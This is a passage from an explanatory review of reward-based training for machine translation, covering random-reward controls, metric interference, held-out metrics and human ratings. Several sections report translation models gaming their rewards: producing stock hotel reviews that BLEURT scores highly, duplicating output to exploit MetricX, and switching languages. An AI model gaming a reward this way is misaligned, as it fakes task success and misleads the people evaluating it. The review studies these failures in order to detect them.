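Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tested whether low-ranked words can rise. Training moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks when sampling was more varied, and subtracting the mean reward also helped. Under domain change, however, more varied sampling lowered plain policy gradient's BLEU score from 22.62 to 21.58, while less varied sampling raised it to 23.82. A system that knows little about the new domain may produce too many bad translations when it explores.

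### Why not train on the references?

The BLEU reward in these experiments required a reference translation for every sentence. Supervised tuning on the same references reached 29.38 BLEU, a gain of 9.03. Policy gradient achieved half that gain and MRT about three quarters. Supervised tuning is simpler and better when references are available.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer consider the reward-only setting worthwhile because it simulates a situation in which people rate a system's translations but nobody supplies correct ones. The system receives only a score for each of its outputs, not the references. The experiment shows that such scores can carry enough information to adapt a system to a new domain.

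Human ratings would be harder to learn from than BLEU because they cost money and vary from rater to rater, while BLEU is free and always gives the same output the same score. MRT also needed five scores per sentence, which the researchers acknowledge makes it less attractive when people provide the scores. If the raters could translate, the same budget might be better spent on a smaller number of reference translations.

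### Reconciling the two results

The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Both papers found small gains when the reward stage reused data that the system had already learned: 0.42 BLEU in the earlier paper and 0.12 to 0.56 in the later one. A side effect of training can account for much of a gain that small. In the new domain, supervised tuning gained nine points, which shows that the system had far more to learn there. Among the rewards, only an informative one improved the scores in that domain.

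A low starting score does not by itself mean that training on a reward will produce a large gain. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* concludes that gains tend to be largest where the starting system is weakest, but in its own results for the larger model, languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. The correlation between starting score and gain is +0.67 across 12 languages, excluding Traditional Chinese, which the paper treats as a special case because NLLB confuses it with Simplified Chinese. Scores are hard to compare across languages, though, and the reward may be less reliable for languages with low starting scores.

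The two papers' results on subtracting the mean reward are harder to reconcile. Kiegeland and Kreutzer list this among the techniques that the earlier analysis missed, and in their experiments it added 0.16 BLEU in the same domain and 1.91 in the new one. But Choshen and colleagues had tried subtracting a constant so that the average reward was zero, and this kept their system from learning at all. They took this as evidence that their gain depended on the rewards being positive rather than on what the rewards measured. Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average instead of a constant, but neither paper explains the opposite outcomes.

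The effect of a constant reward also depends on the learning rate. Under domain change, a constant reward made translations worse at a learning rate of 0.0001. The reported score matches the starting score, probably because no later version of the model did better on the development data. At 0.00001, the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 BLEU. Choshen and colleagues list a rate of 0.005 but combine it with warm-up and decay, so their actual step sizes may have been quite different.

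None of this explains why a constant reward gained 0.41 BLEU in one same-domain experiment and 0.01 in the other. The two systems differed in size, training data and optimiser settings, and one received a reward per word while the other received one per sentence. A constant-reward result from one set-up therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, and a gain of half a BLEU point needs its own control before anyone credits the reward.

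### Hallucinations in an unfamiliar domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer gave their system rewards in the new domain. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether reward training also helps in domains absent from the training data. They trained German–English systems on medical text only, first by maximum likelihood and then by MRT, and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. In a second experiment, they trained on legal text in German and Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, and tested on blogs.

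With label smoothing in the first stage, MRT raised the average German–English score on the unfamiliar domains from 11.2 to 12.0 BLEU and the Romansh score from 18.0 to 18.7. Scores on text from the training domain barely changed, going from 58.9 to 58.8 for German–English and staying at 53.9 for Romansh, so testing only on that text would have missed the gains.

The researchers also counted hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. Two native German speakers with bilingual training rated 500 out-of-domain translations per system as fluent, partially fluent or not fluent, and as adequate, partially adequate or inadequate. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partially fluent but inadequate.

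| First-stage training | Hallucinations before MRT | After MRT |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% | 29% |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 26% |

On text from the training domain, the hallucination rate was only 1 to 2% before MRT. If the judgements are treated as independent, each reduction has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the evidence suggests fewer hallucinations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.44 for fluency and 0.54 for adequacy, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

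A lower count does not always mean a better translation. The Koran sentence *So höre nicht auf die Ableugner* tells the reader not to listen to the deniers. The maximum-likelihood system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. After MRT, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong and less fluent. Wang and Sennrich consider this an improvement because the system at least attempted to translate the source word, and because a reader is less likely to trust the result.

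They attribute the reduction to exposure bias. After the first few words of an out-of-domain sentence, the maximum-likelihood system gave similar probabilities to the words of the correct translation and those of an unrelated medical sentence, so it could easily continue a hallucination once it had begun one. MRT raised the probabilities of the correct words more than those of the unrelated ones. It also made wide beam searches less harmful. With a beam of 50, the label-smoothed system hallucinated in 39% of translations before MRT and 32% after.

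If exposure to its own outputs is what helps a system, an uninformative reward might help too. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain experiment, neither a constant reward nor training on the system's own translations improved BLEU, which suggests that exposure alone is not enough. But they did not count hallucinations, and MRT itself can't provide a constant-reward control. If every output has the same loss $c$, the expected loss is

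$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\, c = c$$

whatever probabilities the system assigns, so the update is zero.

### Why GRPO needs a different control

The same problem arises with GRPO. Identical rewards make every advantage zero, which leaves only the KL penalty. A constant added to informative rewards cancels too:

$$\frac{(r_i + C) - (\bar{r} + C)}{s} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

*PEGRL* (2026) proves that, for a system that corrects draft translations, rewarding the quality of the corrected version gives the same advantage values as rewarding its improvement over the draft, because the draft's score is the same for every correction in the group.

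A constant reward gives GRPO no training signal, so the lack of a gain under one is not evidence that the real reward caused the original gain. A useful control needs rewards that differ within each group but are unrelated to translation quality. One option is to assign each output a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. In a group of eight, all the flips match only once in 128 times, so almost every group produces an update.

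Shuffling the real rewards within each group matches normal training more closely than a constant reward does. In the earlier example of the delayed train, shuffling would assign the same four advantages to the translations at random. The updates would keep their usual sizes, and only the link between reward and translation quality would be removed.

### Random rewards in mathematics

The best-known results with random rewards come from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised that score by 29.1 percentage points, and coin-flip rewards raised it by 21.4. By this measure, most of the apparent benefit did not require information about which answers were right.

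Their proposed explanation resembles peakiness. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. The researchers trace this to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits the change to 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when the average advantage is zero. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve the model, although some runs improved by chance.

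A stronger baseline would also have reduced this gain. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several such papers, including this one, and argue that reward training should at least beat prompting with worked examples.

The effect depends heavily on the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen gains to test problems the model had already seen. In its tests on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in a Llama model too, and calculates that the clipping bias is too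 small to teach the model anything useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, treats the cause as unresolved. It recommends random-reward controls and tests on more than one model family, since 44 of the 46 training studies it reviewed used a Qwen model.

A random-reward control has to start from the same model as the main experiment, and it needs enough runs to give a reliable average. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model, saved at slightly different points in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 4.5 percentage points over 16 runs, but its best run reached 80.0%. The earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points.

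### Controls for translation with GRPO

These results matter for translation because many recent systems start from the same kind of model. Yang and colleagues, for example, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B. A general-purpose language model may add comments to a translation or answer in the wrong language, and it could learn to stop doing either from a reward that carries no information about translation quality. In mathematics, Shao and colleagues gained 13.8 percentage points by rewarding any answer in the required format. The equivalent control for translation would reward every output that contains only text in the target language.

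Few machine translation studies test this directly. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* varies the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of training data but does not include a random reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) comes closer. It compares four rewards for Tibetan–Chinese translation while keeping the model, data and training settings the same.

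| Reward | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning and correct language | 0.7164 |
| BLEU and correct language | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, similarity of meaning and correct language | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and similarity of meaning | 0.2312 |

If the gains came only from extra training steps or a peakier distribution, the four scores should be similar. They differ widely, so the content of the reward affects the result. Yang and colleagues likewise found that two alternative reward models led to severe reward hacking, partly because those models could not distinguish failures to follow instructions from poor translation.

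The Tibetan–Chinese comparison still doesn't show how much an informative quality reward adds. The final score measures similarity of meaning, which favours the system that trained on a similar measure. Removing the language requirement causes by far the largest drop, which suggests that much of the score depends on simply answering in Chinese. A fifth system, trained only to answer in the correct language, would show how much of the 0.7164 score remains without any reward for translation quality.

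## Scoring with a metric that was not the reward

A random-reward control can show that the content of a reward mattered, but not what the system learned from it. A system trained on COMET may translate better, or it may produce more of whatever COMET overrates, and its COMET score rises either way. Researchers can try to tell which happened by scoring the system with a metric that was not the reward, but this works less well if that metric makes the same mistakes as COMET.

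### Why the reward overstates the gain

A metric's score $m$ for a translation is the translation's quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Suppose a system samples four translations of one sentence, and the metric's errors average zero.

| Translation | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −6 | 74 |
| B | 76 | +5 | 81 |
| C | 72 | +3 | 75 |
| D | 68 | −2 | 66 |

The average score and average quality are both 74, so the metric measures this system correctly. But choosing the translation with the highest score, B, raises the score by 7 points and the quality by only 2, so the other 5 points are error. GRPO would also reinforce B the most. It would reinforce C slightly and A, the best translation, not at all, because A's score equals the group average.

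If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the share of a higher score that reflects quality is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's error has one of 4, quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so a translation that scores 10 points higher is on average only 3.6 points better. The share is smaller when the candidates are about equally good, as they often are with a strong system.

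Training also changes what the system writes, and the metric may make larger errors on the new outputs than on the old ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RIVAL* with colloquial subtitles from real-world videos. They trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the weaker Qwen model they wanted to improve, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. Under GRPO the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's scores showed the same outputs first moving closer to the strong translations and then further away. The system also began to produce translations of text that was not in the source. To address this, the researchers retrained the reward model on the system's latest outputs in every round and made it predict BLEU as well.

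### BLEURT's universal translations

A reward can also fail completely while its score keeps rising. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They applied MRT with one metric at a time as the reward and tracked the others. The metrics were BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore (which compares word vectors from a pretrained network), BARTScore (which uses the probabilities of a text-generation model) and UniTE (a learned metric similar to COMET). The table shows how far some of the scores had moved for English–German when each reward peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

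| Reward | Change in the reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE (with source and reference) | +22% | −39% | −2% | −4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |

With BLEURT as the reward, the system produced one of two almost identical German hotel reviews instead of a translation for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences. The reviews praise the location and the staff and include the non-word *hilfehilfsbereit*. This text scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123" and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you", on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score highly whatever the reference is. With BARTScore as the reward, the German–English system often wrote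 "Mallorca!" over and over.

Using BARTScore as the reward lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions, while using BLEURT did so mainly for translation out of English. The researchers trace the hotel reviews the system produced to the English–German training data, which contain many similar reviews and so made them easy to generate. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had the same bias. BARTScore's weakness may come from its use of a text-generation model, since such models assign high probability to simple repetition.

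Yan and colleagues consider COMET and UniTE more robust because the other scores changed smoothly when either was the reward. That judgment seems too favorable to UniTE, since using it as the reward lowered BLEU by 39%, from 28.4 to about 17, and COMET fell too. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of the drop reflects correct translations with freer wording.

A shorter experiment would have missed the flaw, because COMET and UniTE also improved early in the BLEURT run. For English–German, BLEURT peaked only after 5,750 steps, while COMET and UniTE peaked within about 600. The common practice of keeping the version with the highest reward selected the collapsed system.

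Adding the ordinary likelihood loss prevented the collapse, and worked best when MRT had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET in the reward also prevented it. To check for repeated outputs, the researchers calculated the entropy of the output sentences, which is $\log_2 3003 = 11.55$ bits if all 3,003 are different. Training with BLEURT alone lowered it to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, and adding BERTScore or COMET brought it back to 11.55.

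This shows that the system no longer repeated itself, but the evidence for better translation is weaker. Combining BLEURT and COMET in the reward raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, but the system was trained to raise COMET, and UniTE uses the same pretrained network. Yan and colleagues found that metrics that share a pretrained network tend to move together. They also acknowledge that their method can't find a defect common to all the metrics. The collapse doesn't mean that BLEURT is always a bad reward. The next section covers human ratings of the systems that Shu and colleagues trained with it.

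### Related metrics share the inflation

Almost any second metric exposes a system that writes hotel reviews, but moderate score inflation is harder to detect. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem as metric interference, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. One experiment used quality estimation to choose 80,000 training pairs from a pool of 10 million. The other generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-V2, a language model specialised in translation, and chose one by MBR decoding. Neither experiment used a metric as a training reward. The results below are for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest.

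| How the output was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

When either learned metric selects the output, its own score rises by more than a point and the other's falls slightly. By Kocmi and colleagues' conversion for ordinary systems, a COMET gain of this size would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that the conversion no longer holds here. In the other three directions they tested, COMET and BLEURT both rise whichever of them selects the output, so those averages alone would not reveal a problem.

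To look for hidden inflation, the researchers compared changes in score sentence by sentence. They first compared two versions of Tower-V2, one ten times the size of the other, both using greedy search. No metric had influenced the difference between them, so it showed how COMET and chrF normally change together. With MBR by COMET, this relationship shifted, and COMET rose by almost 2 points on average on sentences where chrF stayed the same. MBR by BLEURT caused a similar but smaller shift in COMET. The researchers also found a similar distortion when they used human scores in place of chrF. Some of the 2-point rise may be genuine, because chrF can miss an improvement in meaning.

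The simple model above explains why a related metric doesn't escape. Suppose that a held-out metric has errors of the same size as the reward's, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two. For each point that selection adds to the reward, the held-out metric rises on average by

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With standard deviations of 3 for quality and 4 for error again, a 10-point rise in the reward contains 3.6 points of quality. A held-out metric whose errors are independent of the reward's also rises by 3.6, matching the real improvement. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out metric rises by 6.8, nearly double the real improvement. A better reward checked with an independent metric could also produce a rise of 6.8, so that number alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

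Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. They train a regression model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to select. They then use the model's predicted COMET score for the affected system instead of the actual one. The correction needs no human ratings. The other metrics' scores may be inflated too, but the researchers expect a varied set of metrics to dilute the bias.

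The researchers tested MintAdjust on a 2024 contest system that had used COMET for MBR. They measured how closely each metric agreed with human raters when comparing that system with others, where 1 is perfect agreement. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest systems, the figures were 0.6846 and 0.6775. One variant with different inputs reached 0.8656 over all comparisons, but the researchers found it by trying several on the same test data. The more useful result may be that replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX, two other learned metrics, would not have helped, since both did slightly worse than uncorrected COMET.

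### From decoding to reward training

Pombal and colleagues leave training on metric preferences to future work, but expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences a system's parameters than when it picks the output directly. Their filtering results fit this expectation. Each of the three quality-estimation metrics gave the best score to the system trained on the data it had selected, but filtering improved scores on most metrics.

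There is reason to expect the same of moderate reward training. Some of a metric's errors are specific to one sentence, and others follow a pattern, such as overrating fluent output. MBR benefits from both kinds because it uses the metric to score the candidates it chooses from. A trained system translates new sentences without the metric, so it can benefit only from error patterns it has learned. That may be why reward training raised COMET much less than MBR did for Ramos and colleagues, though a smaller real improvement could also explain the difference.

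However, the worst case is much worse under reward training than under MBR. MBR can only choose among translations that the original system already produces, so it would hardly ever pick a hotel review for an unrelated sentence. Reward training can make such a review the most likely output. Inflation can therefore be higher in a reward-trained system than the amount measured under MBR, particularly after long training without a likelihood term or a strong KL penalty.

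### Wrong languages and padded translations

Quality estimation, which uses no reference, is especially prone to such failures. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used MetricX without references to train LLaMAX3, an open multilingual language model, with GRPO on untranslated news text. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX measures whether two texts have the same meaning but does not check whether the output is in the requested language. In one of the paper's examples, the system was supposed to translate an English sentence into Chinese but wrote Korean. The output scored −2.36 on MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0, and 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET.

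A much smaller Qwen model learned to exploit MetricX in a different way, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can take a reference as an optional third input, placed after the translation, so the second copy served as a reference that matched the first. The larger models in the study did not do this.

Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward, in a method they call WALAR:

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{QE}} + 20F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

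Here $r_{\text{QE}}$ is the MetricX score, and $F$ measures word alignment. $F$ combines the share of source words with a counterpart in the translation and the share of translated words with a counterpart in the source. Omissions lower the first share and additions lower the second. The language check also masks passages copied from another language, since copied words would align perfectly.

In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in all languages into word fragments in the same way. The xCOMET scores include a penalty for output in the wrong language. Both scores are averages for translation out of a set of representative languages.

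| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The third row shows that a held-out metric can mislead when it is related to the reward. With MetricX as the reward, the held-out xCOMET score rose by 5 points while spBLEU fell by more than 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation, in which the system adds content that is not in the source. Average length alone doesn't prove this, since the original model's outputs were even longer. But adding the word-alignment term raised spBLEU by nearly 6 points and slightly lowered xCOMET, which suggests that xCOMET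 did not penalise the additions much.

With the full reward, GRPO raised average spBLEU over 1,414 translation directions from 17.27 to 19.49 and xCOMET from 64.97 to 71.34. The researchers also used the reward to pick the best of 32 sampled translations for ordinary supervised training, which produced 70% of GRPO's spBLEU gain but only 36% of its xCOMET gain. Some of GRPO's extra xCOMET points may therefore come from errors that xCOMET shares with MetricX, although spBLEU may also have missed real improvements.

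spBLEU was not fully held out either. Liu and colleagues used it to choose the weight of 20 and to select which language directions to train on. They did so on purpose, because they expected the learned metrics to be inflated. The choice among six weights, made on separate validation data, probably explains little of the final gain. Human annotators also preferred the trained system, by 42% to about 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and by 51% to about 10% for English–Kannada, with the rest ties.

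### Failures that appear in only some directions

Rewards from language models can fail in a similar way. Yang and colleagues compared several rewards under GRPO, starting each run from the same supervised system. One was a language model that scores each translation separately, and another was a scorer trained on pairs of better and worse translations. Their own reward model, GRRM, ranks a group of translations together. The scores below come from BLEURT and gpt-oss-120b, a language model used as a judge.

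| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEURT | Judge | English into seven languages: BLEURT | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 67.07 | 85.50 | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 68.71 | 88.21 | 66.55 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 68.69 | 88.78 | 61.44 | 75.40 |
| Scorer trained on pairs | 68.06 | 88.86 | 56.53 | 64.93 |
| Language model, separate scores | 68.63 | 89.01 | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| GRRM | 67.41 | 89.85 | 64.65 | 83.86 |

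Training with a language model that scored each translation separately produced the worst system in the table, with a judge score of 8.15 for translation from English. The system had begun to answer in English whatever the target language was. Answering in English is correct when translating into English, and there the same reward produced the second-best judge score. Testing only Chinese-to-English translation would have shown a clear gain on two held-out measures.

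Yang and colleagues also found that this reward climbed close to its maximum early in training, which left GRPO little to learn from. The problem also occurs with larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it scored them separately, and to 22–40% when it compared them side by side.

Training with BLEURT as the reward did not collapse in this experiment. It gave the highest BLEURT scores, as expected, but most of the improvement also appeared in the judge's scores, including a gain of 16 points for translation out of English. Training with GRRM gave higher judge scores but lower BLEURT scores. The starting model, training method and length of training all differed from those of Yan and colleagues, so it is unclear why the model did not produce hotel reviews this time.

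### Literary translation

Held-out metrics also need to suit the text. Good literary translations often depart from the wording of the source, and *DeepTrans* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier findings that COMET and its reference-free version, CometKiwi, correlate poorly with human judgement of such translations. The paper's own results include an example, from a test in which five people fluent in English and Chinese compared four systems on 200 passages from Samantha Harvey's novel *Orbital*. A system's human score is the share of cases in which they chose it as best minus the share in which they chose it as worst.

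| System | CometKiwi | Human score for literary quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on translations | 77.40 | −0.120 |
| DeepTrans after GRPO | 76.65 | +0.252 |
| DeepTrans before GRPO | 76.54 | −0.241 |
| DRT-14B, fine-tuned on reasoning and translations | 70.99 | +0.109 |

DeepTrans's CometKiwi scores barely differ before and after reward training, although people clearly preferred the later version. DRT-14B scores more than 6 points lower on CometKiwi than a system that people liked less. The raters also ranked DRT-14B higher for fluency and accuracy, so they were not simply favoring style over meaning.

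But a metric that ranks finished literary translations poorly can still reveal a change during training, as CometKiwi did for DeepTrans. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the reward by scoring each translation from 0 to 100. Halfway through training, DeepTrans drifted into the style of classical Chinese poetry, with words that are uncommon in modern Chinese. Its CometKiwi score fell sharply, while GPT-4o, the judge used for evaluation, still scored these translations above those of the starting system. Wang and colleagues attribute the style to a bias in the reward model and consider it unsuitable for most literature. The style later disappeared, but a version trained with a 3-point reward scale only became more classical.

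### When the judge is a language model

Researchers increasingly use language models as the held-out measure, because these models can explain their scores and follow detailed criteria. But language models now also provide rewards, as in the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report*. A judge that evaluates such a system on similar criteria partly repeats the reward. In *DeepTrans*, one of the GPT-4o evaluations used the same prompt as the reward. Changing the model but keeping the prompt removes only some of the shared error, as with the classical style.

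Pombal and colleagues also found interference between judges when they used two evaluation models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose Chinese–English translations. Choosing with either model raised the average scores from both, but lowered scores on the conventional metrics COMET and chrF.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence if they rely on the same cues. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to the original article, a different task from translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. No language model in the test matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time.

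An older metric is sometimes more accurate than a large language model used as a judge. Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart. It picked the translation that people had rated higher in 86% of cases for English–Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but in only 59% for Chinese–English, against 77% for GPT-4o.

How researchers ask for the judgement matters at least as much. Yang and colleagues paired expert translations of idioms, slang and technical terms with a weaker model's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the expert's version higher in 51% of cases when it scored the two separately, and in 89% when it saw them together. CometKiwi ranked the expert's version higher in 47%. The test is somewhat unfair to learned metrics such as CometKiwi, because the researchers used whichever of the weaker model's four outputs had the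 highest BLEURT score.

For their final evaluation on such texts, Yang and colleagues gave the judges a reference translation and an expert's notes on the difficulties. They compared their system with SeedX-PPO, another reward-trained system with higher BLEURT scores. Two further judges, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both preferred the new system. In 91 cases the two agreed but BLEURT did not, and they chose the new system 71 times and SeedX-PPO 20 times. The researchers inspected some of these cases and found serious errors that BLEURT had missed, such as wrong numbers and reversed meanings. These errors are better evidence than a score alone because readers can check them.

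### Choosing a held-out metric

A metric is held out only if it played no part in development. This rules out the reward and any metric used to filter training data, tune settings, decide when to stop training or rerank outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sets a good example by selecting translations with CometKiwi alone and evaluating them with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and one other learned metric, all with references, as well as human ratings for English–Japanese. Of these metrics, xCOMET is the least independent of CometKiwi because the two belong to the same family.

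The held-out metric should also differ from the reward in its pretrained network, its training data and, where possible, the information it receives. If the reward is a quality-estimation model, the held-out metric should use reference translations. Learned metrics are often trained on similar human ratings, so it is worth reporting at least one overlap metric, such as chrF, which makes different kinds of errors. Overlap metrics can still mislead. A moderate fall in BLEU may only reflect freer wording, as with back-translation, but a fall to zero means the system has stopped translating.

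Metrics also differ in whether they favour adequacy or fluency, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) shows. In its data, the two criteria disagreed about which system was better in 26 to 33% of comparisons, and in those cases a metric can match only one of them. If a reward favours adequacy, a held-out metric that also favours adequacy won't reveal a loss of fluency.

Researchers can detect some of the worst failures without a quality metric. Separately for each translation direction, they can identify the language of each output, compare its length with the reference and count repeated sentences. These checks would have caught the hotel reviews, the Korean output and the answers in English.

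If the reward and a substantially different metric both rise, reward hacking is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Their agreement doesn't show how large the improvement is, because the two may still share some errors, and conversions from metric points to human preferences assume that no system was trained on the metric. When the two disagree, the reward is more likely to be wrong, because training can exploit errors in the reward but doesn't target errors in the other metric. But a held-out metric can also miss a real improvement, as CometKiwi did with *Orbital*.

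## Asking human raters whether the reward-trained system is better

Automatic metrics can share errors, so people also have to read the translations. In Google's 2016 evaluation, the mean rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 after reward training, but several other groups report that people preferred the reward-trained system. How much we can conclude from such a preference depends on whether the two systems differ only in reward training, who the raters were, how many translations they judged and how good the comparison system was.

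### Two raters and 100 Chinese sentences

Shen and colleagues ran one of the earliest such comparisons for their minimum risk training (MRT) system. They randomly selected 100 source sentences from their Chinese–English test sets and asked two evaluators to compare the translations from before and after MRT, without telling them which system produced which.

| | MRT better | Equal | MRT worse |
|---|---|---|---|
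| Evaluator 1 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Evaluator 2 | 53% | 22% | 25% |

A sign test shows whether a preference like this could be luck. It drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Evaluator 1 preferred MRT in 54 of 76 decided cases, so the two-sided probability is

$$2 \sum_{k=54}^{76} \binom{76}{k} \frac{1}{2^{76}} \approx 0.0003$$

For evaluator 2, with 53 of 78, the p-value is about 0.002. Chance is a poor explanation for either result. But both evaluators read the same 100 sentences, so their results don't amount to a sample of 200.

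The size of the preference matters as well as its significance. If raters prefer the reward-trained system in a share $w$ of $n$ comparisons and the other system in a share $l$, the net preference is $d = w - l$, with a 95% interval of roughly

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w + l - d^2}{n}}$$

Evaluator 1's net preference is 32 percentage points and evaluator 2's is 28, each give or take 16. Even the lower ends of these intervals, 16 and 12 points, would be a worthwhile improvement.

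The comparison isolates the effect of reward training fairly well. MRT started from the best maximum-likelihood system, and further maximum-likelihood training made that system worse, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the raters' preference. But a better-regularised system might have kept improving.

The main reservation is that the comparison system was weak. It was a small recurrent network, and MRT raised its average BLEU score by 6.39, about eight times the gain that Google's raters failed to notice. Its mistakes were also easy to see, even for raters without special training. Where one reference mentions two Senate foreign policy assistants, the maximum-likelihood system wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the MRT system translated the phrase correctly. Shen and colleagues did not report human ratings for English–French or English–German, where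 MRT gained only about 1.5 BLEU. Their evaluation is good evidence that reward training can repair a weak system, but today's systems rarely make mistakes of this kind.

### Crowd workers and a learned reward

BLEU may have been the wrong reward in Google's experiment, and by 2021 there were learned metrics, trained on human ratings, that might work better. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) tested this by training Transformers with either smoothed BLEU or BLEURT as the reward.

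Their method ranks translations instead of using a policy gradient. For each source sentence, the system produces ten candidates by beam search, and the reward metric picks out the best and the worst. The loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; m - s(y_{\text{best}}) + s(y_{\text{worst}})\right)$$

where $s$ is the system's own score for a candidate and $m$ is a margin that grows with the difference in reward. Training raises the best candidate and lowers the worst until the gap between their scores reaches the margin. An older version of this loss lowered the system's current favourite even when that translation was nearly as good as the best one, and Shu and colleagues found it unstable with BLEURT.

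The table shows how each reward changed the two metrics. All translations are into English.

| Source language | BLEU as reward: BLEU | BLEU as reward: BLEURT | BLEURT as reward: BLEU | BLEURT as reward: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.77 | −0.003 | −1.27 | +0.028 |
| Romanian | +0.36 | +0.002 | +0.06 | +0.008 |
| Russian | +0.91 | +0.008 | −1.13 | +0.069 |
| Japanese | +0.11 | +0.020 | −8.06 | +0.048 |

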